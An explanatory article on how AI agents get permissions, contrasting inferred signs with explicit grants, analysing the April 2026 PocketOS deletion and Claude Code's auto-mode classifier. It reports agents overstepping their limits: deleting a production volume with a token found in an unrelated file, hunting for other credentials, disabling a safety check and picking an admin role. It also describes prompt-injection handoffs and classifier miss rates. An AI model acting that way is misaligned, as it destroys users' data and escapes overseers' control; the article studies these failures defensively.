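# How AI agents get their permissions: labels, tags and settings compared with grants for named resources

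## How an agent's permission is decided

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a user's goal by calling tools, which are ordinary software functions that read files, send mail, or change or delete records. Authorization is the decision whether an actor may carry out a particular action on a particular resource, such as a database, file or account. Operating systems have made these decisions for more than half a century, mostly about programs whose steps a programmer had fixed beforehand. An agent's model picks the steps as it goes, so nobody knows at the start exactly which actions will need permission.

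An agent's tools and passwords determine what it can do, but someone with authority over the resource decides what it is allowed to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that a list of tools shows which calls an agent can make, while authorization determines which of those calls it is allowed to make.

Software can determine a permission in two ways. It can infer it from signs, such as a resource's name, a tag on it, a settings file or a tool's description of itself. Or it can look up a grant, which is a recorded decision by someone with authority that an actor may do something. Some grants name both a particular resource and an environment, which is a separate copy of a company's system kept for one purpose, such as staging (for testing) or production (for real users).

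### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "delete the old test database". The company's cloud account holds three databases, named `orders-prod`, `orders-test` and `orders-test-2024`.

The developer's sentence gives the agent a goal and an action, but it doesn't name a database, and no program can check it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls this implicit delegation. Explicit delegation would produce something a machine can check, such as a record listing the permitted operations, the objects, the time window and how far the agent may pass the task on.

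Next the model lists the databases, reads their names and chooses a tool and a target. It picks `orders-test-2024` because the name looks like that of an old test database. At this point the agent can make a choice within its permission, or it can widen that permission. Zhou and Zhang illustrate the difference with an agent that has permission to send a report to a partner's contact person. If a trusted directory lists the contact as Alice, using her address settles a choice within the permission, whereas following an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob would widen it. Similarly, a database's name is decent evidence of which database the developer meant, but poor evidence that the developer may delete it or that no live service depends on it. An agent that concludes it may delete a database because the name contains *test* has inferred a permission. At the software company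 PocketOS in April 2026, an agent's deletion resulted from assuming that a token and an environment were what their names suggested.

Before the call goes out, the software around the model may decide whether to run it at once or ask the developer first. It often decides by reading its own settings, so permission can be inferred here too. Asking can produce a real grant, but only if the question shows the exact database and the developer reads it.

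The software then attaches a credential, typically a token, which is a string of characters that the cloud service accepts as proof of who is calling. Each credential has a scope, the range of actions and resources it covers. If an administrator issued this token only for deleting `orders-test-2024`, its scope is a grant that the service can read. Tokens are often much broader. Surapani and colleagues describe static keys that cover a whole account. Even OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act for a user at another service, specifies the particular resource only in some of its forms.

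A credential can also omit limits that somebody set carefully. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the agent's policy correctly records both the content and the recipient. But the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service validates that credential correctly and would also deliver the summary to Bob.

The cloud service makes the last check. It confirms that the token is genuine and covers deletion, then deletes the database. A check at this stage often identifies only who holds the credential, Surapani and colleagues note, so the developer's sentence and the model's reasons don't affect the result. The service could also look up a list of who may delete this particular database, which would be reading a grant, or test the database's tags against a rule.

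### Three kinds of inference

Inference enters this story in three places, and it works differently in each.

The model's answer is a guess based on a name. It can change with the wording of the request or with other text the model has just read, and nobody has written down the rule behind it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat a model's output as an input to the authorization decision and never as the decision itself.

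The agent's software reads a settings file. For example, a line in a file in the project folder might let the delete command run without asking the user. The software applies that line the same way every time. This relies on the assumption that whoever wrote the file was entitled to give the permission, which is reasonable if the developer wrote it but much less so if it came with a stranger's code.

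A policy engine, the program that evaluates a cloud provider's access rules, compares tags. A tag is a key-value pair attached to a resource or an actor, such as `env=test`. When an agent tries to delete a database and both the database and the agent's account are tagged `env=test`, the engine allows the deletion if an administrator has written a rule that matching tags are enough. This is called attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which access depends on rules that compare attributes of the actor, the resource, the action and the situation.

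Comparing tags involves no guessing, because the same tags always give the same answer and the administrator intended the rule. But it is still an inference that the tag describes the database correctly. If a colleague copied customer records into `orders-test-2024` last month and didn't change the tag, the engine will apply its rule correctly and allow the records to be lost. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that ABAC is only as good as the source of its attributes, and they warn about decisions based on attributes produced by the model the rules should restrain.

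A permission can therefore be both explicit and inferred. A tag policy applies an explicit rule to an inferred fact. A grant that explicitly names one database may also depend on inference, if a model guessed from the developer's sentence which database to name.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of confusion between a user's authority and a program's. It tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into runnable form) was stored in a directory named SYSX. It kept statistics on its own use in a file in that directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write any file in SYSX. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.

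The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler can't refuse files in other directories, because users have good reasons to name them. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access there, and refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The staff added a way for a program to state whether it was using the user's authority or its own, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. A confused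 deputy is a program in this position that is led to use its own authority for a purpose that whoever granted that authority never approved.

Agents are the same kind of deputy. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but the read-only limit is lost in the handoff. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The attacker only has to get text in front of a model, which will act on it with some probability, whereas Hardy's user had to type a file name into a command.

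Ambient authority makes such confusion easy. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper's example is the Unix function that opens a file. The calling program names the file but presents no particular permission, and the system grants or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under. An agent has ambient authority in the same way if its software attaches one account-wide token to every call. The token covers deleting `orders-prod` even if nobody intended it to.

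A capability both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging file. A user who has no capability for BILL cannot give the compiler one. For the database, the developer would give the agent a reference that points to `orders-test-2024` and permits its deletion, so the agent would never have to choose a database by name.

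Hardy had a stake in this answer because his employer built a capability-based operating system, but the argument doesn't depend on that product. Even with capabilities, Miller and colleagues point out, a program that tries all of them until one works can still become a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues observe that a capability for an entire email service still allows far too much, and they found no agent framework that applies the capability approach from end to end. Capabilities also don't help a developer who passes on the wrong reference.

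Least privilege means that every program should run with the smallest set of permissions its task needs. An agent that has to find and delete an old test database needs permission to list databases, and later permission to delete that one. It never needs an administrator's token. At Tymshare, if the compiler had held a licence for the statistics file alone, a user could not have made it overwrite BILL, but could still have made it overwrite the statistics file. Least privilege therefore reduces the damage a confused deputy can do, but does not prevent it from misusing the permissions it has.

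The smallest set of permissions an agent needs also depends on its plan. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that prepares a report from approved records on the user's own machine with one that fetches a larger dataset and sends it to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task doesn't require them. They propose that the agent first look for a plan that needs only the permissions it has already been granted, and request more only if it finds none.

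### Four questions

Four questions bring out how any of these arrangements works, whether it rests on a sign or on a grant.

An agent's possible permissions depend on who can change the labels, tags, settings or grants that decide them. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user named O'Hara. To learn whether O'Hara could ever reach file X, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the rule that sets the access, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. If tags decide which databases an agent may delete, everyone who can edit the tags can give an agent that permission, possibly including the agent itself.

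What a permission covers can change after it is granted, depending on what it is attached to. A permission attached to a name applies to whatever currently has that name, and an account-wide token also covers databases added to the account later. Actions have the same problem. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted inputs stay the same. An approval attached to the tool's name would then cover behaviour that nobody had approved.

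An agent's permission can change between approval and action. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved and then waits in a queue. While it waits, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved will still carry out the order under the old limit. Shajari's remedy is to stamp each approval with a version number and compare it with the current one when the order takes effect. Shajari tested this in one domain, with a simulated broker, so the test shows that the mechanism can work but gives little evidence of how it would perform in a live market. Some effects can't be stopped by a later check. For example, withdrawing a credential does not cancel a request that a service has already accepted.

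An enforcement point is the component outside the model that allows or refuses each action, so an instruction in the model's prompt doesn't count as one. Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make a model propose fewer unauthorized actions, but it can't guarantee that the model will propose none. They list six places for an enforcement point, from a guard beside the model to a check inside the service that owns the resource. A check at the resource is harder to bypass than one near the model, but it may lack the information about the task that a check near the model has. The cloud service, for example, can refuse a token that lacks deletion rights, but it can't determine which database the developer meant.

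The enforcement point also needs a rule for when it finds neither a sign nor a grant. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system should deny access by default and identify the conditions that permit it. Under that rule, a database in the developer's request that has no tag and no grant stays where it is until someone with authority over it decides otherwise.

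## PocketOS, April 2026: a token and an environment taken at their names

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its production database ran on Railway, a cloud hosting service. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database while working on a staging task. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

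Most of the story comes from two people with a stake in it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, when he thought three months of data were gone. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the company had recovered the data. Neither published a log of the agent's steps.

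### The deletion and the recovery

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when a password or key didn't match the one the system expected (a credential mismatch). Though nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for storage that outlasts the programs using it.

The agent needed a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, using Railway's command-line program. The agent put the token into a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control Railway. The request named the operation `volumeDelete` and gave a volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

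Railway confirms the second half of this account. Abdelwahab quotes the same command and says the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it on a production volume. The API accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a deployment script. Crane is the only source for the staging task and the credential mismatch.

The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect vehicles, but the restored database had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

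The data came back about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated 27 April in which Crane says Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told him the data had been recovered. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Cooper had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed the figure, counting from when he and Crane connected. But Crane's first post says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and it quotes a reply. The recovery therefore took no more than 30 minutes once Cooper's team started on it, but PocketOS was without its current data for far longer.

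Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, and he cited a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all backups. That warning is still in Railway's *Backups*. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded and made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The recovery shows that a usable copy survived somewhere, but Crane couldn't reach it without Railway's help. Railway later published a guide saying that volume backups don't protect against deletion of the volume.

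### Two guesses about reach

Crane created the token for domains and assumed it was limited to them. He says he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete production volumes. Railway had no record of why he created the token, so it could not compare requests with that purpose. It did have a record of the token's scope, which covered everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane's assumption gave the agent no permission, but it led him to leave a very powerful credential where the agent could read it.

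The agent later wrote that it had assumed deleting a staging volume through the API would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume's ID. The deletion request had no field for an environment. Version 4.42.1 of Railway's command-line program sends an environment's ID with every request to attach or detach a volume, but sends only the volume's ID with a request to delete one. If the agent did rely on a limit to staging, nothing in the request set that limit.

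Ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguished a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one particular environment. Its section on deleting a volume said that the operation permanently deletes the volume and all its data. A careful reader would at least have wondered whether "the volume" meant every instance of it.

It's still unclear how a request about staging affected production. One ID may have covered instances in both environments, or the ID may have belonged to a volume that only production used and the agent mistook it for staging's. Evidence from Railway's forum favours the second explanation. In the thread *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, serendipity-sws asked how to remove an unused staging copy of a database without touching the live one. A Railway employee answered that each environment's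 volume is independent, but warned that deleting a service from its own settings removes it from the current environment, while deleting it from the project's settings removes it from all of them.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he treats its answer, a list of the rules it had broken, as testimony. An opinion piece on The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, replies that the model could list the rules because they were in the text it had been working from, and that its answer explains nothing. The piece cites no research on how well models explain themselves, but a narrower version of its point is hard to dispute. The model wrote its answer after the deletion, with its rules, the command and Crane's question all in its context, and it could have written the same admission whatever had led to the command.

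For instance, the agent may have copied the production volume's ID by mistake and never considered what `volumeDelete` could affect, and its confession would be just as plausible. A log of the agent's steps would be much better evidence, because it would show where the ID came from and whether the agent had looked up which environment it belonged to. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" is a guess about its reasons too. The confession is useful where someone can check it against another source. For example, Crane confirms that the rules it quotes match his project's rules and Cursor's published wording.

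### Which token would have refused the call

Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token that a customer can create in the dashboard, plus OAuth. An account token can do anything its owner can do. A workspace token covers everything in one workspace, a team's shared area. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat this token as equivalent to workspace administrator access. A project token works in only one environment of one project, so it is narrower than its name suggests. With OAuth, the user selects workspaces or projects and approves a role in them. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and administrator roles for workspaces, and viewer and member roles for projects.

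| Credential | What it reaches | `volumeDelete` on the production volume |
|---|---|---|
| Account token (the kind the agent found) | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Runs |
| Workspace token | Every project in PocketOS's workspace | Runs |
| Project token for production | The production environment of one project | Runs |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment of one project | Should fail |
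| OAuth token with a viewer's role | The workspaces or projects the user selected | Should fail |
| OAuth token with a higher role | The workspaces or projects the user selected | Depends on what the role may delete |

Crane claimed that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning like the account with full control of a computer, and that Railway didn't limit tokens by environment. He was wrong about environments, since Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens as restricted to a single environment in August 2025. But customers couldn't limit a token to particular operations, as he said. The Daily WTF's writer went through the steps of creating a project token and found no way to choose what it could do.

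If the agent had had access only to a project token for staging, it could still have sent the request. At the last check, Railway would have compared the staging token with the production volume and returned "Not Authorized".

It is not entirely clear how that comparison works, because the request doesn't specify an environment. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, the user 0xsikipon reports that project tokens can create and delete volumes but can't rename them. The user's explanation is that a renaming request contains only a volume ID, so Railway has no environment to check the token against and refuses. Refusing is the safe default, but a deletion request also contains only a volume ID, so Railway must find the environment some other way. Nobody seems to have published a test of a staging token against a production volume. If one ID did cover both environments, the result is harder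 to predict.

If the domains belonged to live services, the narrowest token Crane could have used for his job was a project token for production. The Daily WTF points out that a key able to change production's domain settings could also delete production's volumes, so Railway would still have accepted the agent's request. In a later guide for agents, Railway advises, "Choose the narrowest token that does the job". On 24 April, following that advice would have protected other projects and workspaces from the agent, but not PocketOS's database.

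A token that covered only domain changes would have stopped the call, but Railway's dashboard didn't offer one. Railway's page on OAuth scopes doesn't list a permission for domains alone either, although some forms of OAuth can name a single resource. PocketOS could have built the limit itself with a small program that held the token and offered two functions, one to add a domain and one to remove it. The agent would have called those functions and never seen the token.

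Giving an agent a narrow token is also not enough if it can reach a broader one, since this agent searched for one. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's remote server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The server issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and offers a fixed set of tools, so Abdelwahab concludes that an agent can't "go rogue". That is true at most for calls that go through the server. An agent that can also run shell commands could find an old account token in a file and call the API directly, as happened at PocketOS.

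Railway's command-line program had checks that might have helped. Version 4.42.1 looks for the volume only in the selected environment, so an agent using it in staging with the ID of a production-only volume would have got an error. It also shows the volume's name and prompts the user to confirm the deletion, and it requires a second login factor if the user has turned that on. But the program runs these checks before it sends the deletion request, and the agent wrote its own request with `curl`, a command-line tool for sending requests. Checks in a client protect only people who use that client, because anyone who has the token can send requests without it.

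### Repairs that left the authority alone

In August 2025, Railway began giving customers 48 hours to restore a volume they had deleted in the dashboard (Railway, *Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025). Deletions through the API stayed immediate. After the incident, Railway applied the same delay to the API, according to its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

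Ten days before the incident, Railway's documentation presented permanent deletion as an ordinary function of the API, and version 4.42.1 of the command-line program sends the same `volumeDelete` operation. In a statement that Good Morning America carried, Cooper attributed the old behaviour to a "legacy endpoint", which makes it sound more obscure than it was.

With the delay in place, Crane could have undone the agent's request and restored the volume in minutes, without a public appeal to Railway's chief executive. A delay also helps when someone with permission to delete a volume picks the wrong one, an error that no token can prevent. The delay is probably the best fix Railway could have made in a week.

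Delaying deletion doesn't change what the token permits, though. An account token left in a file can still delete every volume its owner can delete, and somebody has to notice within 48 hours. The delay also doesn't help if an agent uses the same token to read stored passwords or to replace a working configuration with a broken one. Abdelwahab says that Railway will review how it presents tokens, so that customers can see what access each one gives. Clearer presentation could have corrected Crane's guess about the domain token, but it wouldn't have given him a token for domains only.

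### Rules in a prompt and limits outside it

PocketOS had given its agent written rules. One of them, as the agent's confession quotes it, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git keeps the history of a codebase, and the rule's examples were two git operations that can destroy work. Deleting a volume through Railway's API isn't a git command. In the confession, the agent treats the deletion as an even worse breach of the same rule. That reading is sensible, but the rule could prevent the deletion only if the model applied it to a case its author hadn't listed.

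Better wording would have helped only up to a point. In jeremyccrane's thread on the forum Hacker News, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, the commenter maxbond borrowed a distinction from workplace safety. An engineering control makes an accident physically impossible or much harder, while an administrative control tells people not to cause it. A prompt is an administrative control, and Crane takes much the same view in his post, calling system prompts (the standing instructions that software sends to a model) "advisory, not enforcing" and asking for limits in the API and the token system.

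An agent from Replit, another company that sells AI coding tools, had caused a similar loss in July 2025. The Information reports that it deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission. A code freeze, an order to leave the software unchanged for a time, has the same weakness as PocketOS's rules if it exists only as an instruction to the agent, because the agent keeps its credentials and they still work on the database. To enforce the freeze, someone would have to revoke the agent's write access to production until the freeze ended.

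Instructions take almost no effort to add, and they can express things that no token can, such as an order to stop and ask when two credentials conflict. Enforced limits also get in the way of legitimate work, and people respond by using broader credentials. 0xsikipon could rename a volume only with a workspace or account token. In an earlier forum thread, *GraphQL API Authentication Error*, timolegros wanted the most restrictive token for safety but switched to an account token after finding that a project token didn't work for the request. A limit that is too coarse can therefore leave more powerful tokens in use than a customer would like. Checking each command separately, as the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code does, is meant to avoid that problem, but it relies on another model.

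### Who was at fault

Cooper's statement emphasized the customer's role, citing a "rogue customer AI" and a token with full permissions. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. The Daily WTF agreed with much of his criticism of Railway but also blamed PocketOS for not reading the documentation on backups, leaving a key where an agent could find it, and relying on one company for both its data and its recent backups.

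PocketOS could have prevented the worst of the damage by keeping a recent backup outside the volume. According to the documentation, deletion through the API was permanent and also removed the volume's backups. The company did have an older copy that survived, but with a more recent one it would have lost a day of data instead of a quarter's. The Daily WTF goes beyond the evidence when it says that PocketOS put the key in source control, the shared history of its code. Crane mentions only a file, and Abdelwahab places it on the user's machine.

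Crane's main demand was that Railway add a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an email to the owner. The Daily WTF doubts that this belongs in an API, since a caller with the right credentials has already passed a strict check and cloud providers rarely ask for more. That objection is fair for scripts that run at night, when nobody is there to confirm anything. It's weaker here because a token for changing a domain was enough to pass Railway's check. The delay that Railway chose gives owners most of the protection Crane wanted without stopping the scripts.

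Cursor's and Anthropic's roles are the hardest to assess. The agent took an action nobody had requested, using a credential nobody had given it, and a better model or a stricter tool would do that less often. Crane quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop destructive commands. The Daily WTF responds that Cursor's documentation describes a weaker protection for outside tools, a request for human approval that users can switch off. Crane doesn't report whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the `curl` command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company.

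Railway bears more of the responsibility than Cooper's phrase suggests. Only Railway could have offered a token limited to domains. It had also recognized the danger of instant deletion eight months earlier, when it gave dashboard users two days to undo a deletion but did not give the same protection to deletions made by programs.

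## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier that reads names, settings and the user's words

Even if Cursor did ask someone at PocketOS to approve the `curl` command, the request could have helped only if that person read it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who answer prompts all day stop reading them closely.

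The acceptance rate doesn't prove this by itself, since most requests were probably for harmless commands. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives stronger evidence. Users accept 97% of single commands but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a request to run the tests. Many users had stopped answering prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

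Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview, began making it the default in August 2026, and now starts new interactive sessions in it on every plan. Auto mode infers most of the permissions it gives from settings, a written description of the company's systems, names, and what the user has typed.

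### The order of decision

Claude Code takes each action through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that settles it.

Claude Code first checks rules that a user or administrator has written as patterns, such as the opening words of a command. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, which prompt the user for approval, then allow rules. The first match decides, even if a later rule fits the command more closely. For example, a rule that denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool also blocks a harmless listing command that an allow rule permits by name. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code applies these rules itself, so nothing in the model's instructions can change the result. However, the rules match the text of a command, not its effect, so they don't fully contain a program.

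Auto mode disables any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. Users often write these rules to avoid prompts, but the rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

If no rule determines whether an action is allowed, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder, except for sensitive files such as the agent's own settings. Anthropic reasons that a developer can review these edits in the project's version history. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

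The classifier's rules are written in ordinary language and have their own order of precedence. A hard-deny rule blocks an action whatever the user has said. A soft-deny rule blocks it unless an exception applies or the user has explicitly asked for that exact action. Anthropic ships more than twenty blocking rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion, production deployments and searching for usable credentials. Anthropic also instructs the classifier to judge a command by its effects rather than its wording.

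Fixed patterns can't replace this judgement, because many of the limits developers want depend on circumstances. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) studies the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. One such rule allows `npm publish`, which releases a software package, only when the team is making a release. A fixed rule can block the command or require approval every time, but it can't take into account whether a release is under way. An automatic count put the share of written rules that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover at 16.6%, and a manual check of a sample suggested that the true share was lower.

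The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions kept with the project. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It normally doesn't receive tool outputs, such as command results and web pages, either, which keeps hostile text away from it. When Anthropic tested adding the explanations and tool outputs, the classifier got worse at catching unauthorized actions. When given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

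Each review begins with a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step. When it blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. It also refuses to run an action if the classifier gives no usable answer, which is the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The reviews add a delay, and customers on Enterprise plans or the API pay for the extra model use.

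### A description of trusted places

At the start of a session, the classifier trusts the folder the agent is working in and its configured remotes (copies of the project on a server). It treats everywhere else as external, so sending company data there looks like a leak. Someone can change this by listing other repositories, storage buckets and internet domains as trusted.

The entries are sentences, not patterns, and Anthropic advises customers to write them as they would describe their infrastructure to a new engineer. An entry might say that the company keeps its build files in a bucket called `acme-builds`. Such an entry is close to a grant, because a person with authority has named a particular place. It lets the agent send data to the bucket but doesn't permit the agent to delete the bucket. However, it applies to every session under the same settings, whatever the task.

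Auto mode accepts such a list from the user's personal settings, from settings the organization manages, or from a file the user names when starting the program. The classifier ignores a list in the project's own settings files. Those files come with the code, so a downloaded project, or a program that runs during its build, could otherwise mark a stranger's server as trusted. Other agent software has had flaws of this kind.

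CLAUDE.md often sits in the project too, and the classifier does read it. Anthropic gives "never force push" as an example of what to put there. (A force push replaces the server's history of a branch, which is a separate line of work in a project.) A prohibition is fairly safe to accept from anyone, because at worst it stops the agent from doing something useful. A sentence that loosened the agent's limits would be much more dangerous, and a model that reads both in one file has to distinguish them.

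Claude Code can also draft the list. It reads the project's documentation and remotes, and the hosts and buckets in commands the agent ran recently. The user then accepts or discards the whole draft. A bucket could therefore become trusted because the agent has used it before. If the user accepts the draft, someone with authority has decided to trust that bucket, but only if the user reads the draft more carefully than people usually read permission prompts.

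Developers can't remove their organization's rules. They can add their own, but an exception they add can override one of the organization's soft-deny rules. Anthropic warns that the combined list isn't a firm boundary and tells administrators to use the fixed deny rules for anything that must never happen.

### Names that call for caution

Until someone lists the company's production systems, the classifier treats any host (a machine on the network) or namespace (a named division of a computing cluster) as sensitive if its name contains "prod" or "production". The agent then needs the user's explicit approval before it opens a shell (a session for typing commands) there.

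Suppose a company runs its production database on a host named `db-7` and keeps invented records for testing on a host named `prod-copy`. A developer asks the agent to find out why a query is slow, and the agent tries to open a shell on one of the hosts.

| Rule | `db-7` (production) | `prod-copy` (test) |
|---|---|---|
| "prod" in the name means sensitive (the default) | Rule doesn't apply; other checks remain | Blocked until the developer approves a shell on this host |
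| An administrator lists `db-7` as sensitive | Blocked until the developer approves a shell on this host | Rule doesn't apply; other checks remain |
| Imagined opposite: no "prod" in the name means permitted | Shell opens | Rule doesn't apply; other checks remain |

The default rule misclassifies both hosts. With `prod-copy`, the developer only has to add a sentence of explanation. The error is more serious with `db-7`, because the agent may get a shell on a production machine. But the name gives the agent no permissions that it wouldn't have without the rule. Other rules still apply. For instance, Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists a default block on deleting any stored resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. That rule protects the database on `db-7` whatever the host is called, and as written it fits the PocketOS deletion well.

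Under the imagined opposite rule, the same mistake about `db-7` would let the agent take an action that another check might have stopped, because the missing letters would count as permission. Anyone who could name a machine could also give the agent access to it. When a name only triggers caution, a misleading one can cause a false alarm or fail to raise one, but it can't grant access. The agent at PocketOS apparently treated the word "staging" as permission.

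Listing `db-7` corrects both errors, but the list replaces the rule about names instead of adding to it. If the administrator lists `db-7` and forgets a third host called `prod-billing`, that host loses the protection its name gave it. A company that uses the list therefore needs to include every host it wants protected.

Branch names work in a similar way. The agent may normally send changes to any branch of the project it is working on, but if a side branch has a name like `production` or `release`, the classifier considers whether sending changes there would amount to a deployment.

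The classifier makes a riskier assumption about repositories. It treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or something in the conversation, indicate that it is public, and it accepts private repositories as destinations for confidential material. It could therefore let an agent push confidential material to a public repository with an uninformative name. To limit this risk, Anthropic has the classifier judge the content against its other rules, and in August it added a check on whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

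### The job with the closest name

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one case, a user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

Anthropic objects that the user may have meant a different job, and that the chosen job could have belonged to someone else. The second objection matters more for authorization. The user had permission to cancel their own job and stated that limit by saying "my", but a similar name doesn't show who owns a job. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the agent widened the permission by choosing from everybody's jobs, whereas choosing among the user's own would have been a choice within it.

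The classifier couldn't have determined ownership, because it doesn't receive the cluster's reply. It can't even distinguish a job identifier the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text out, and instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. One default exception lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. Having created a job is much better evidence of ownership than similar names.

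The log records other cases in which an agent went beyond the user's request. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit an authentication error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. A third retried a failed deployment with the safety check turned off.

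Anthropic adapted these cases to illustrate what auto mode should block, so they don't show how reliably it blocks them. In August, Anthropic described three actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company. In one, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to help but takes steps the user wouldn't have approved. OpenAI has had a similar problem. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reports that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests.

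### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated attempts, many of them disguised, to send sensitive data to outside destinations.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
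|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look makes auto mode bearable to use by cutting wrongly blocked actions from roughly 850 in 10,000 to about 40. But it also allows some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught, and the share of overeager actions that got through more than doubled.

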